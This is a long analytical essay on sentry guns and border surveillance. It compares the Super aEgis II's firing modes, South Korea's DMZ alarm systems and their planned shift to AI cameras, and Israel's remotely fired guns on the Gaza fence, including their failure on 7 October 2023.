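Asian Scientist Magazine's *Hello, World! Meet 10 Made-In-Asia Robots* (2017) likewise attributes the password to fears that the gun would engage on its own without warning. DODAAM has reportedly exported the gun to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use it to protect air bases and other important sites. According to the company, all its users had chosen the human-in-the-loop mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen take both this claim and the account of the redesign from a single 2015 BBC article, so the public evidence on how customers set the gun comes from DODAAM itself.

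DODAAM's customers asked for a human command, which the company had not planned to include. They feared mistakes, a concern that weakens as recognition improves, and DODAAM was reportedly already working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform. A buyer who thought a human should decide regardless of the error rate would have asked DODAAM to remove the automatic mode, but the company kept it and added two other modes.

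### What a mode setting is worth

The password keeps unauthorised people from unlocking the gun, but it doesn't ensure that an authorised operator has looked properly at the person on the screen. If the operator enters it at the start of a shift and firing then stays unlocked, the manual command is the only remaining safeguard against firing on a false alarm. If the operator has to enter it again for each target, it also forces a pause of a few seconds. DODAAM and its customers do not appear to have disclosed which procedure applies.

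It is also unclear whether an operator, a base commander or a DODAAM technician can change the mode, and each would pose a different risk. An operator might switch to automatic out of fatigue, and a commander might do so because of an intelligence warning. StrategyPage (2020) reports that DODAAM can modify most of the safety features at a customer's request, so that the gun detects targets automatically and then fires under software control.

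StrategyPage is an unreliable source on the Super aEgis II. It places most of the guns on the DMZ, where Boulanin and Verbruggen say there were none. It also identifies the gun that failed there in May 2020 as a Super aEgis II and speculates that the sensors found nobody to shoot at, whereas the army blamed a broken firing pin in a remotely fired K-6 machine gun. Still, the report about safety features is plausible, because DODAAM has already changed the firing arrangement once at buyers' request and could change it again for a buyer who wanted fewer safeguards.

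Logging would make a change of mode harder to hide. If a gun in automatic mode killed a man and someone switched it back to manual five minutes later, an investigator who arrived afterward would see only the approved manual setting. To reconstruct what happened, the investigator would need a record of every mode change and firing command, with the time and the user's identity, stored where the post's staff could not edit it. It is not publicly known whether the Super aEgis II keeps such a record.

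Outsiders can verify even less, because the turret turns, the loudspeaker broadcasts a warning and the gun fires in much the same way in all three modes. A very fast shot would not prove that the software fired, since an operator may have been waiting with a finger on the button. An inspector could see which mode the gun was set to, but only on the day of the visit.

A physical interlock would be easier to check than the mode setting. The commander could hold a key needed to close the firing circuit, and an inspector could seal the box around the circuit. This would slow the response in an emergency, and a state that wants automatic fire available in wartime would probably refuse. The mode setting does not bind the state that owns the gun, but it is still worth having because it reduces accidents and keeps a careless operator from firing by mistake.

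Keeping a human in the loop has very little disadvantage against a single intruder, because a person detected at night 2.2 kilometres away needs more than 24 minutes to walk to the gun. Automatic fire becomes valuable when many people attack at once, and the case for deterrence depends on that situation.

### The deterrence argument

Velez-Green thinks that a fixed sentry gun on a defended border makes war less likely. Critics fear that autonomous weapons make war more likely, because a state that has them loses less by fighting. He argues that leaders often start wars when they expect to gain something and have a good chance of winning, so a stronger defence makes them less likely to attack. A sentry gun strengthens a defence because it doesn't get tired, bored or frightened as human guards do, and it would raise the alarm sooner even with a human in the loop.

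Velez-Green then argues for going further and putting the human on the loop. An operator who has to approve each shot could not keep up with waves of attackers or intrusions at several points, and a sniper could escape before the operator gives the command. South Korean forces are spread thinly along the zone and Seoul is about 35 miles to the south, so they have to hold the line until reinforcements arrive. Pyongyang would know that an attack was more likely to fail against a gun that fires without waiting for approval.

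That last step conflicts with the rest of Velez-Green's account. Automatic firing deters an adversary only if the adversary believes the gun can do it, yet Samsung denied that the SGR-A1 could, and according to Velez-Green, South Korea could not have admitted otherwise. Suspicion might deter a little, but openly declaring the capability would deter more, at the risk of bringing back the bad press.

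The effect may also be small. A government weighing an invasion would give far more weight to artillery, air power and South Korea's American ally than to light machine guns with a range of 800 metres. The argument works better for raids by small groups, but an operator also has the most time in those cases. In 2006 the commerce minister presented the robots as replacements for soldiers. If the army withdraws a guard for each gun it installs, the defence may be cheaper but not much stronger.

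Velez-Green accepts that current sensors cannot tell combatants from civilians. He would therefore use such guns only where anyone who appears can reasonably be presumed a combatant. He considers the DMZ such a place because it has no civilians and most North Korean refugees leave through China. But StrategyPage reports that the people South Korean forces detect crossing the zone are mostly North Koreans trying to escape. Legality aside, a gun that treats everyone there as an enemy would then misidentify the people it is most likely to encounter in peacetime.

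Velez-Green proposes two ways to switch the gun off if it makes a mistake: a "soft kill", in which the operator sends a signal over the link, and a "hard kill", a switch on the machine. He concedes that probably neither would save the first victims. The link may be down in a real attack, and somebody would have to walk up to a firing gun to reach the switch. Even if each gun wrongly opened fire only once in a hundred years of service, the 1,000 that the government expected to buy would together do so about ten times a year.

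### Thirty-two minutes at Cheorwon

An exchange of fire on 3 May 2020 suggests how such a mistake might unfold. At 7:41 am, four heavy machine-gun rounds from a North Korean guard post hit a South Korean one in Cheorwon, inside the DMZ. According to a reconstruction by Yang Nak-gyu, a defence reporter for the Asia Business Daily, the South Korean crew were at battle stations by 7:45 and found the first bullet marks at 7:51. At 7:56 the battalion commander, who was on his way to work, ordered them to fire back.

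The crew tried to do so with the K-6, a remotely fired gun, and failed three times because of the firing pin. At 8:13 the regimental commander, who was following events on video, ordered them to use a lighter machine gun, and they carried it into position and fired 15 rounds. Five minutes later the division commander ordered another 15, which the crew fired from a K-6 by hand.

Nobody has established whether the North meant to shoot. The United Nations Command (2020), which supervises the armistice, could not determine this and found that both sides had violated the agreement. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff called the shots accidental, and the military cited thick fog and a change of shift at the North Korean post. However, the South Korean Ministry of National Defense called them a provocation in its *2020 Defence White Paper*. Yang argues in *Three Unresolved Questions About the GP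 Shooting* that four hits within one or two metres point to careful aim. He also notes that both armies usually keep their guns trained on the opposite post, in which case an accidental burst would have landed there too.

A sentry gun that fires only at people approaching it would have done nothing that morning, because nobody was approaching. But Velez-Green's sniper example requires a gun that returns fire at once. Such a gun would have shot back in fog that cut visibility to a kilometre or less, ten minutes before the South Koreans found the first bullet marks. If the North Korean burst was an accident, the soldiers who fired it would have come under fire before they could tell their officers what had happened, and might well have deliberately fired again.

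The human response was not very restrained. Three commanders at three levels ordered fire, and the crew fired thirty rounds in reply to at least four. Without the broken firing pin, they would have first returned fire about ten minutes sooner. Still, officers could see for half an hour that no further attack was following, and the shooting stopped there. The broken pin is also a reason not to replace guards with guns, since the post could return fire only with soldiers there to move and fire other weapons.

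Accidental shots are not rare on this front. Lee (2025), in *Another Accidental Machine Gun Discharge in Frontline After a Month*, reports that South Korean units fired a K-6 machine gun round by mistake during inspections on 23 April and 28 May 2025. After the second shot, the unit immediately broadcast a message to the North, and the South saw no unusual movements there. The broadcast could help only because people on the other side had time to hear it before they reacted. If North Korea had guns that returned fire automatically, they would have fired before any explanation arrived.

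Automatic fire would thus help South Korea most during an open invasion, when the attackers' intentions are clear, and would be most dangerous in the ambiguous incidents that actually occur. A government might keep a human in the loop in peacetime and switch to automatic fire when war seems close, but the guns would then be on automatic when commanders on both sides were most likely to mistake a stray shot for the start of an attack.

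## South Korea's border alarms and the move to AI surveillance

South Korea built an unarmed surveillance network along the DMZ, though it does not seem to have put sentry guns along the whole zone. The army tested the system in its 5th Division from 2006 to 2009. By 2016 it had equipped every general outpost (GOP), the posts that guard the fence just south of the zone, according to Kang's *야간·폭설에도 휴전선 침투 감지… AI 초소병, 연말 신고합니다*. Cables on the fence detect contact and cameras detect movement. When either is triggered, a window pops up on a monitor in the control centre and an alarm sounds, according to Kim's column *CCTV 감시장비로 다 막을 수 있나*. Soldiers watch the monitors around the clock and can send out a standby team.

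The Joint Chiefs of Staff investigated two crossings, in February 2021 and January 2022, and documented in unusual detail how soldiers responded to the alarms.

### A swimmer on the east coast

A North Korean man in a diving suit swam for about six hours and came ashore near Goseong at 1:05 am on 16 February 2021. Yang, in *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times*, gives the Joint Chiefs' timeline:

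| Time | What the cameras registered | What the soldiers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1:05–1:38 am | Four coastal cameras caught him five times and two alarms sounded | Nothing |
| 1:40–1:50 am | Nothing, while he crawled through a drain under the fence | Nothing, as the unit did not know the drain existed |
| 4:12–4:14 am | Fence cameras caught him three times | Nothing |
| 4:16–4:18 am | A checkpoint camera caught him twice | Guards noticed him |
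| 4:47 am | | The alert reached key departments and officials |

Soldiers caught the North Korean man at 7:27 am, and he said he wanted to defect, according to The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021).

WRVO (2021), a US public radio station, reported that one soldier was adjusting the computer system when the first alarm sounded and took it for an error. Another missed the second alarm because of a work phone call. The software failed to raise an alarm for any of the three captures after four o'clock. After the guards noticed the man, they took 31 minutes to send out an alert, enough time to walk almost 3 kilometres.

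The problem with the drain was older. Daum's *Cameras caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer* reports that it was one of three drains missing from the list of sites the military managed. The authorities had ordered border units to check their drains after a man escaped to the North through one in July 2020, but the 22nd Division had not done so. That division guarded 30 kilometres of land border and 70 kilometres of coast, while other divisions guarded 25 to 40 kilometres of land border.

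The Joint Chiefs blamed guards for not following procedure. The army removed a major general and referred four other senior officers to a disciplinary committee, according to Stars and Stripes' *General ousted for security failure that allowed North Korean to defect*.

### A man over the fence

On 1 January 2022 a man crossed the fence from South Korea into the North. The military believed he was the man who had defected to the South in November 2020. The Korea Times reported then that the sensors on the fence the defector climbed did not go off.

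This time the alarm worked. It sounded at 6:36 pm, according to Daum's *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times*, and a team of six soldiers went to the fence, the Associated Press (2022) reported. They found no trace of anyone and reported "all clear", according to the editorial *Collapsed discipline*. Three cameras had caught the man five times, but the footage was blurry and the operator missed him. When the military reviewed the recordings, staff searched the wrong minutes because the server's clock was wrong.

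A thermal camera found him inside the zone at 9:17 pm. Commanders assumed he was a North Korean coming south to defect, and at 10:49 pm they confirmed he was north of the demarcation line.

The soldiers had done roughly what a careful procedure requires by sending people to look and checking the alarm against video. But a wrong clock made the video useless as a check, and an empty stretch of fence seemed to confirm that nothing had happened. Later, the thermal camera correctly showed a person, but officers misjudged why he was there.

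### Why operators stop believing alarms

An army study from May 2020 found that an alarm sounded every four and a half minutes on average in each control centre. The opposition lawmaker Lee Chae-ik published the figure after the swimmer's arrival, and the newspaper Herald Business reported it in *GOP 경계 4분30초마다 오작동 경보*. That rate is 320 alarms a day, or about 9,600 a month, while soldiers across a whole division went out about 19 times a month. Even if a division had only one control centre, operators would have dismissed about 500 alarms remotely for each one that soldiers went to the fence to check.

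Kim describes how false alarms wear units down. Animals touch the fence, the standby team runs out and finds nothing, and soldiers grow numb to the sound. He also reports a suspicion that some units turn the volume down or switch the alarm off.

Better training can't remove the underlying problem, which is that real crossings are extremely rare. Suppose 10,000 things move along a stretch of border each day, mostly animals and branches, and the software raises a false alarm for 1% of them. One person really crosses every 100 days, and the software detects 95% of crossings. Over 100 days the operators get 10,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones. The share of alarms that are real is

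0.95 / (10,000 + 0.95) ≈ 1 in 10,500.

An operator who ignored every alarm would be right more than 99.99% of the time. The soldier who took the swimmer's alarm for an error made the same guess that had presumably been right on all his earlier shifts. Improving detection hardly helps, since even a system that caught every crossing would produce one real alarm in 10,001. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

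| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Checking time at 2 minutes each | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 a day | 3 hours 20 minutes a day | 1 in 10,500 |
| 0.1% | 10 a day | 20 minutes a day | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.001% | 1 in ten days | 2 minutes in ten days | 1 in 12 |

Cutting false alarms tenfold saves operators three hours a day. They can look at every alarm properly and turn a second camera towards it. But they will still see about a thousand false alarms for each real one, and one crossing in twenty will set off no alarm. If the designers achieve the cut by raising the alarm threshold and detection falls to 80%, for example, one crossing in five will set off no alarm.

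An army could also raise the share of alarms caused by people by sending a volunteer to the fence once a day. At the lower false-alarm rate, that share would then be about one in eleven, and the unit would learn how often its sensors and its operators miss somebody. The tests would take some patrol time, but they seem more useful than another order to be vigilant. Discipline does matter when soldiers leave drains unchecked or report slowly.

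When the military set up the system in 2012, it required the fence sensors to detect 99% of contacts. The sensors detected only 90% in tests, and the military lowered the requirement to 90%, according to the data Lee obtained. The Joint Chiefs explained the change by saying that the national industrial standard allows 90 to 99%. By 2021, the cameras from 2012 and 2013 were past their planned service life, and manufacturers had stopped making 26 of the system's roughly 120 components.

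### Cameras that recognise people

The old cameras raise an alarm when pixels change, so a tree in the wind can set them off. A military official told Kang that the false alarms tired soldiers so much they had to rotate every 20 minutes. At the army's average alarm rate, that is four or five alarms per shift. Units also had to go out so often that the system freed up fewer soldiers than the army had hoped.

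The procurement agency tested replacements in 2023 and signed a contract with the security company S-1 that November, according to KBS World's *Triển khai hệ thống cảnh giới ứng dụng AI*. The new software classifies a detected object as a person or an animal before it raises an alarm, and the cameras add thermal and short-wave infrared images for night and bad weather. Platoons, companies and battalions see the same video.

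The software should remove many alarms caused by wind and deer. It will help less with alarms caused by farmers and the army's own patrols, because it will correctly label them as people, and it can't help in areas the cameras don't cover.

It is hard to judge how well AI surveillance works on the border. In September 2025 the army said that a trial in the 5th Division, using a model from its own AI centre, had proved considerably more effective than the old method. Yoo's *육참총장, 5사단 창끝부대 방문* gives no detection or false-alarm rate for the trial, and the army does not appear to have published one since. The nearest available figures are from army ammunition depots and commercial security. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *군인 대신 군봇* (2026) reports that similar cameras at the depots correctly recognise people, animals and other objects about 90% of the time, and that the number of guards has fallen by about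 10%. Park's *45년 데이터와 AI 기술의 결합* cites S-1's claim that AI filters out 78% of the 2.5 million signals its commercial control centres receive each month.

Neither figure would be good enough for the stretch of border in the example. Filtering out 78% of 100 daily false alarms leaves 22, well short of a tenfold cut. A 90% recognition rate could be much worse, because if the software mistook one animal in ten for a person, 10,000 animal movements a day would cause 1,000 false alarms. A buyer therefore needs the number of false alarms per post per day, measured over a winter and a summer, not a general accuracy score.

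### From 22,000 guards to 6,000

South Korea has about 450,000 active troops across all services, short of the 500,000 considered necessary for wartime, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korea looks to outsource military base security to private firms*, and only about 118,000 boys were born in 2023. On 7 April 2026 the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, announced that AI surveillance would allow him to cut the GOP guard force from about 22,000 to 6,000. The others would move to rear bases and come forward in an emergency, as Yun (2026) reports in *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops*. Two days later Ahn said that 6,000 was a target for about 2040, with a review at each stage.

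The army gave parliament its timetable on 19 October 2026, as described by Hwang (2026), in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*, and by Oh (2026), in *육군, 군단별 'GOP 경비여단' 만든다*:

- **October 2027:** the 5th and 22nd Divisions set up the first units that do nothing but guard the border. Combat brigades now take turns at this.
- **2028:** the army finishes upgrading the present surveillance system. In early 2024 the ministry had still hoped to equip all GOP and coastal units by 2026.
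- **2031:** coastal surveillance moves to AI.
- **2033:** an AI control system for border operations is complete.
- **2040:** robots, drones and sensors work alongside about 6,000 guards.

Along the 248-kilometre border, the cut would reduce the force from about 89 guards per kilometre to 24. If they work in three shifts, eight per kilometre would be on duty at a time. A call-out of six soldiers, like the one in January 2022, would then take most of them away from their other tasks, so false alarms would disrupt guarding more than they do today.

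The Dong-Ilbo's *병력 6000명-AI로 지킨다는 휴전선* (2026) collects the objections. A retired general who had commanded a front-line division said such a system could watch a wide area with few people but not stop a surprise mass attack by North Korea. Critics also point to Israel, whose sensor-lined fence Hamas overran in 2023. Kim Seung-kyum, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told parliament that year that Israel's failure had begun with overconfidence in its technology.

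The ministry's best answer is that the 16,000 soldiers freed from guard duty would still be serving and could train for combat. This meets the general's objection only if they can reach the fence in time. It doesn't meet Kim Seung-kyum's, because a smaller guard force has to rely more on the alarms. The army chief, Kim Gyu-ha, seems to accept part of the criticism. Jeon reports in *김규하 육군총장, ‘50만 드론전사·공간력 혁신’이 미래 핵심* that he conceded in April that the present system falls short for wartime tasks, and said the army could not cut the guards quickly.

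### Robots near the demarcation line

On 21 September 2026, a North Korean mine injured three South Korean soldiers inside the DMZ. In October, South Korea's army chief, Kim Gyu-ha, said he had told General Xavier Brunson, who commands US forces in Korea, that robots and drones should go in instead of soldiers. Brunson agreed that they could reduce the danger, but both men wanted thorough testing first, The Korea Times reports in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*.

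Kim worried most that a machine could stray over the demarcation line and cause an incident. A drone flying at 15 metres per second, 300 metres from the line, can reach it in 20 seconds, so its lost-link behaviour is especially important. A drone that flies straight home when it loses contact might cut across a bend in the line, and one that lands at once might leave its cameras and data where neither side can safely fetch them. If jamming corrupts a drone's satellite positioning, the drone could cross the line while its operator's map still shows it in the South. North Korean soldiers who saw it overhead would not be able to see that the crossing was accidental.

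The army, the defence ministry, the Joint Chiefs and the United Nations Command are studying how to use the machines safely. The army is also exploring digital replicas of the terrain, in which engineers could cut a robot's link thousands of times without risking a real crossing. But a replica contains only what its makers know about, so a replica of the 22nd Division's terrain would have lacked three drains.

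Field trials will have to find the rest. In a recent project, a government-funded AI mine detector found 75% of non-metallic mines on a standard test site but only 41% in natural terrain, according to *65억 들인 AI 지뢰탐지기, 군 도입 '0건'*, by a different Kim. The military never adopted the detector.

### What officials leave to humans

Officials have been fairly clear about who controls the surveillance systems. A procurement official told Kang in 2024 that soldiers at company level control the new camera system and respond to what it finds. Oh's *GOP 철책 대신 AI·로봇* describes the 5th Division's trials, in which robots patrol near the fence while soldiers control them from farther back.

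They have said much less about weapons. The army's plan for 2040 includes exploding drones, counter-drone systems and fixed remote fire-control systems, none of which is part of the present camera network. In April 2026 the army said that it eventually wants a single control system combining surveillance, detection and strike, according to the Kyunghyang Shinmun. "Remote" suggests that an operator would fire the fixed weapons, but the army does not appear to have said who would authorise a shot or what the drones could attack on their own. Spider's Web's *Usuwają tysiące żołnierzy z granicy*, a Polish article on the plan, says that people will still make the most important decisions, but it names no official who promised this.

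Ahn visited a front-line guard post on 13 August 2026 and told the soldiers to respond to any incident firmly and by conditioned reflex, Oh reports in *안규백 국방장관, 육군 5사단 GP·GOP 점검*. He was probably urging general readiness, and quick reactions would have helped in 2021. But a soldier who fires by reflex has no time to find out whether the person on the screen is an attacker or a swimmer who wants to defect.

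## The remotely fired guns on the Gaza fence

Israel added guns to its surveillance network on the Gaza border in 2008, and its soldiers have killed people with them. The Israeli arms company Rafael makes the system and sells it as Sentry Tech. The army's name for it appears in English as See-Shoot, Spot and Strike or Spot and Shoot. Greenberg (2008), in *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza*, reported that soldiers in an operations room could now watch the fence and fire at the push of a button.

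Each gun stands on an unstaffed tower under a metal dome or a folding shield. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* reports that a fibre-optic cable connects the gun to the control centre, and that the plans also linked it to ground sensors and to crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Haaretz's *IDF's newest heroes* (2010) describes the control centre at Kissufim, where six soldiers aged 18 and 19 watched black-and-white screens and switched to radar in fog. The gun's operator had a raised seat in the middle of the room. All four battalion command centres along the border had similar rooms.

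Public sources disagree about the spacing of the towers and the calibre of the guns. Haaretz's *Lethal joysticks* (2010) puts a tower every few kilometres, while The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control* puts one every few hundred metres. Along a 60-kilometre border, the first spacing would mean about twenty guns and the second perhaps two hundred. *Lethal joysticks* describes a heavy machine gun with half-inch (12.7-millimetre) bullets, but Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gives a calibre of 7.62 millimetres. The heavier gun can hit people 1 to 1.5 kilometres away.

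Early reports made Sentry Tech sound more autonomous than it was. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) described automatic sensors that would shoot anything entering the border strip, then explained that an operator elsewhere could authorise the shot. Defense Industry Daily wrote that a human still had to activate and fire the gun, "for now". Sentry Tech therefore has a human in the loop, and there appears to be no public record of one of its guns firing without a command.

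Before Israel withdrew from Gaza in 2005, Gabi Ashkenazi, then the army's outgoing deputy chief of staff, explained that the army would lose depth, the room between its soldiers and its enemies. To compensate, it wanted to gain time by getting pictures immediately through the network. It also wanted to control the border without sending patrols into ambushes and booby traps.

### From sighting to shot

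*Lethal joysticks* gives the fullest public account of the procedure, and the army let Haaretz interview operators and their officers for it. Suppose a man walks towards the fence carrying something long. A lookout notices him on her screen. She has watched the same block of land for months and knows many of the people who live there or visit. She judges from his gait and what he is carrying whether he is a civilian or an attacker, a step the army calls "incriminating".

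The shift commander then comes to look at the screen. If she agrees that it is an incident, she passes it to the operations room next door, where officers decide whether to use the gun. The battalion commander or his deputy has to approve the incrimination and decide whether to open fire, and the commander often comes in to see the picture for himself. A lookout qualified on the gun takes the operator's seat only after an order. An officer in the adjacent room controls one of the gun's two safety catches.

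Instead of ordering a shot at the man, the commander can have the dome opened to show the gun, or order a shot near him to scare him off. Major Uri Avital of the Field Intelligence Corps told Haaretz that Palestinians had learned what to expect after the dome opens. A child or someone who was lost might not know. If the commander orders the operator to hit the man, she aims with a joystick, presses a button and hears the gunfire through her equipment.

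The procedure's strength is that several people can stop a shot and no one can fire alone, but they may all be judging the same picture. They can also come to rely on each other. Avital called the lookout "the authority" on what the man is holding, while Bar Keren, an operator, said she could only make recommendations and the battalion commander decided.

Suppose the lookout has mistaken a spade for a rifle, and each of the three people after her would catch such a mistake half the time. If they judge independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. But if they have all heard that the object is a rifle and then look at the same unclear image, whatever misled the lookout will probably mislead them too, and all three may miss the mistake nearly half the time. A view from a second camera or a drone would protect the man better than a fourth approval.

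### What fits into two minutes

According to Haaretz, authorisation takes less than two minutes. It is unclear whether that time starts when the lookout first sees the man or when she reports him, and whether two minutes is a limit or a typical time. If the lookout, the shift commander, the operations room and the battalion commander take turns, they have less than 30 seconds each on average, which is enough time to look at a picture but hardly enough to get a better one.

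The National reported that the army at the time enforced an unmarked closed zone up to 300 metres deep on the Gaza side. Crossing it at a walk takes 200 seconds, so a two-minute procedure would end 80 seconds before the person reached the fence. A man running at 4 metres per second would reach the fence 45 seconds before the commander approved the shot.

The army could therefore respond more slowly to most people who approach on foot. The lookouts could follow a man from a kilometre away, which gives them 11 minutes to have a patrol meet him at the fence. But a man with a rifle or a bomb can do harm before he gets that far, and Ashkenazi wanted to keep patrols out of ambushes. Both arguments for acting faster depend on whether the man is armed, which is the hardest thing to tell from a screen.

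### The operators

Only women operated the guns in 2010. Haaretz attributed this to manpower, and Shlomo Brom, a retired general, told The National that the work did not break the social taboo against women risking their lives. Operators needed at least a year's experience of watching the Gaza area, and the army preferred those who had completed a commanders' course. The gun course lasted one week, including a two-day workshop on stress and fear. It could be short because the operators had already practised the hard part of the job, telling a farmer from a gunman, while watching the area.

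Colonel Tal Braun, who ran the field intelligence school, said no graduate of the course had ever failed to carry out a shooting. This shows the soldiers were willing to fire. Judging the course would also require knowing how often an operator had objected to firing and how often the person she shot turned out to be unarmed.

Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2010 that remote weapons could lead to a "PlayStation mentality to killing". Keren compared her joystick to a PlayStation's and called the job "very alluring", but also said that killing with one was no simple matter. Braun denied that the work was detached. A few interviews that the army arranged aren't enough to settle the question. Distance may make killing easier, but a lookout who has watched the same families for a year and is in no danger herself may also have less reason to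 fire than a frightened soldier on foot.

### The people shot

The army refused to tell Haaretz how many people its operators had shot. The newspaper reported that they had apparently shot several dozen in the first two years, and called those people terrorists, the army's word. According to The National, the army admitted using the guns in December 2009 to kill at least two Palestinians several hundred metres inside the fence. People that far away need several minutes to walk to the fence, so the operators had time to wait unless the people had weapons that could reach the Israeli side.

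A senior Israeli official quoted by Defense Industry Daily said that "nobody has any business approaching our border fence". Velez-Green wanted to apply the same presumption in the DMZ. But people in Gaza live close to the fence, and The National reports wide criticism of the army for firing on civilians who entered the closed zone. If being in the zone counts as evidence of hostility, the lookout's knowledge of who lives there loses much of its value.

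The army does not appear to have published a review of any of these shootings, or a total for the years since. Israel's Supreme Court has ruled on live fire at the fence, but the case was about mass protests. The shootings would be easy to review, since a camera points wherever the barrel does and at least two officers take part in each decision. Outsiders have not seen the camera footage, if the army kept it, so they cannot tell how often the procedure stopped a mistaken shot.

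### 7 October 2023

By 2021 Israel had completed a new $1.1 billion barrier with underground walls, radar, cameras and remotely controlled weapons. According to The Irish Times (2024), Israelis believed the border was impregnable and the army gradually reduced its troops there. Frontline's *Failure at the Fence*, an investigation with The Washington Post based on hundreds of videos, photos and recordings, found "a fragile barrier that gave Israel a false sense of security".

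Hamas attacked at about 6:30 am under a barrage of rockets. Small drones dropped explosives on towers and gun positions, while snipers fired at cameras. Page (2025) writes in *Drones and the Hamas-led Attack of 7 October 2023* that these attacks disabled sensors and remote guns in some of the towers and kept reports of unusual activity from reaching the forces that should have responded. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* (2023) reports that a lookout at Kissufim said the gunmen shot at the cameras until her unit could no longer observe the border. The army denied rumours that a cyberattack had caused the blackout.

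The system did not go dark everywhere at once, however. The military's inquiry into the fall of the Nahal Oz base, which Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* describes minute by minute, shows how much the lookouts there could still do:

| Time | What the lookouts did | What happened around them |
|---|---|---|
| 6:31 am | Reported the first attackers before they reached the fence | An officer warned all forces of an infiltration |
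| 6:33 am | Reported the first explosion at the fence | Attackers drove through in trucks and on motorcycles |
| 6:38 am | Reported a large breach about a kilometre from the base and tried to call for mortar fire | Communication problems and fighting at the mortar outpost prevented it |
| 6:42 am | Their officer, Captain Shir Eilat, described all enemy and Israeli positions | The brigade sent its reserves towards the base |
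| 7:08 am | Eilat heard attackers approaching the command post | More than 40 of them entered the base |

*Women Soldiers in War Rooms on the Gaza Front* (Rotlevy, Harel and Daphna-Tekoah, 2024), an independent oral history based on dozens of interviews, reports that Eilat also shot at attackers with the See-Shoot guns until the whole system was out of action. So the guns, the link and the operator at Nahal Oz all worked for a time, but the attackers still got through.

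The approval procedure is part of the reason. Two minutes passed between the first sighting and the first explosion at the fence, about as long as the army needed in 2010 to authorise one shot. It is not publicly known whether that procedure still applied in 2023 or who approved Eilat's shots. Even with instant approval, an operator could aim at only one place at a time, and the attackers came through the fence in roughly thirty places.

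The operators were also less safe than the system's designers had intended. They sat several kilometres from the towers whose guns they fired, but their base at Nahal Oz was less than a kilometre from the border. The base fell at 8:54 am. At noon, a fire in the command post and an adjacent room killed most of the 22 soldiers sheltering there. In all, 53 soldiers died at the base, including 16 lookouts. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that seven of the ten soldiers taken to Gaza were lookouts.

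Higher headquarters took much longer to understand what the lookouts had reported within minutes. According to JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7*, the military concluded that the attackers had "effectively defeated" its Gaza Division for several hours and that commanders did not realize this at the time.

### Warnings before the attack

The lookouts reported unusual activity in Gaza before the war. Rotlevy and colleagues found that the army had not taken some of these warnings seriously or had misread them. They also cite a journalist's report that a senior commander told one soldier to stop raising the same events or face punishment. A control-room officer told the researchers that the lookouts had little control over what happened to a report.

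These interviews took place after the attack, when everyone knew which reports had mattered. Most strange behaviour near a fence leads to nothing, and a commander who acted on all of it would exhaust his soldiers, as false alarms did in South Korea. But the military's own findings support these accounts. A panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 internal inquiries and in November 2025 named six main causes. One was a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall, Hamas's plan for a mass ground invasion, according to Lappin in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. Israel National News reports that the panel also faulted the Gaza Division for not raising its alert level or changing its deployment.

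On the night before the attack, the army found two breaches in the fence near Nahal Oz and told the brigade and the division at four in the morning. Both were already discussing other signs of a threat, but nobody told the battalions on the border about those signs, because the army wanted to protect its intelligence sources. The lookouts' cameras were working that morning, but the lookouts had no particular reason to expect an invasion.

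Observation also failed. From about six the previous evening, Hamas commanders briefed their men one or two kilometres from the border, in an area the army was supposed to watch, and nobody noticed. Better cameras might not have helped, because a briefing looks much like any other gathering.

Ynet reports that Turgeman's panel judged only nine of the 25 inquiries thorough, including the one on the concept for defending the Gaza border. The evidence is weakest on two of the most important matters. The panel found the inquiry into drones and other low-flying threats incomplete, and the one into the night before the attack inadequate for drawing lessons.

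### The backups

Many of the backups were out of use. The Nahal Oz base's observation balloons, which could have supplemented the cameras on the towers, were damaged. Ynet found that a power cut disabled the neighbouring kibbutz's own security cameras because nobody had paid for a spare generator. The Times of Israel's *Many IDF posts on Gaza border failed inspections* reported that many army posts along the border had failed inspections days earlier.

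The soldiers backing up the guns were not ready to defend the base either. Of the 162 soldiers there that Saturday, 81 were combat troops, more than the 65 attackers in the first wave. But only one soldier guarded the gate, the watchtowers were empty, and the machine guns were locked in a store. The tank crews were not on standby. The army had practised for a raid on a nearby outpost but never for an attack on the base itself. The first air strike at the base came at 7:41 am, more than an hour after the first report.

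The military does not appear to have disclosed whether one control centre could take over another's guns. Doing so might not have helped, because the attackers struck every observation centre in the sector, including the one farther back at Re'im. A backup control room would have needed its own communications and a location well away from the border.

In *The October 7 Hamas attack*, written for the Middle East Institute two weeks after the attack, Carchidi (2023) argues that the technology did not fail. In his view, the sensors and guns worked as designed, and the army made a strategic error by relying on them without enough redundancy and by scaling back its troops. The later inquiries support him on the warnings and the troops, but he judges the guns too favorably. Their job was to stop people from storming the fence, and a gun that a cheap drone can disable in the first minutes of an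 assault is bad at that job, even if it works well at other times.

### More soldiers or guns that keep firing

One lesson is to put more soldiers at the fence. Page argues for less reliance on high technology, though he also wants better defences against drones. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* reports that the army and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, have said they failed by relying on technology. A soldier at the fence doesn't need a cable to see or decide, and if his radio fails, he still has his orders and some idea of who is in front of him.

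Nahal Oz fell even though it had 81 combat soldiers, so more soldiers alone would not have been enough. Extra soldiers would have needed posts, weapons at hand and practice at defending their own base. Every day they would also have faced the snipers and bombs that led the army to install the guns, and frightened soldiers can make fatal mistakes too. Still, after some of the towers were lost, the base fell because soldiers were not ready to defend it.

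The other lesson is to build guns that keep working when the link fails. Designers could give the gun a second cable, a radio link and its own power supply, which can keep an operator in charge for longer, or they could let it carry on firing without an operator, which removes human control.

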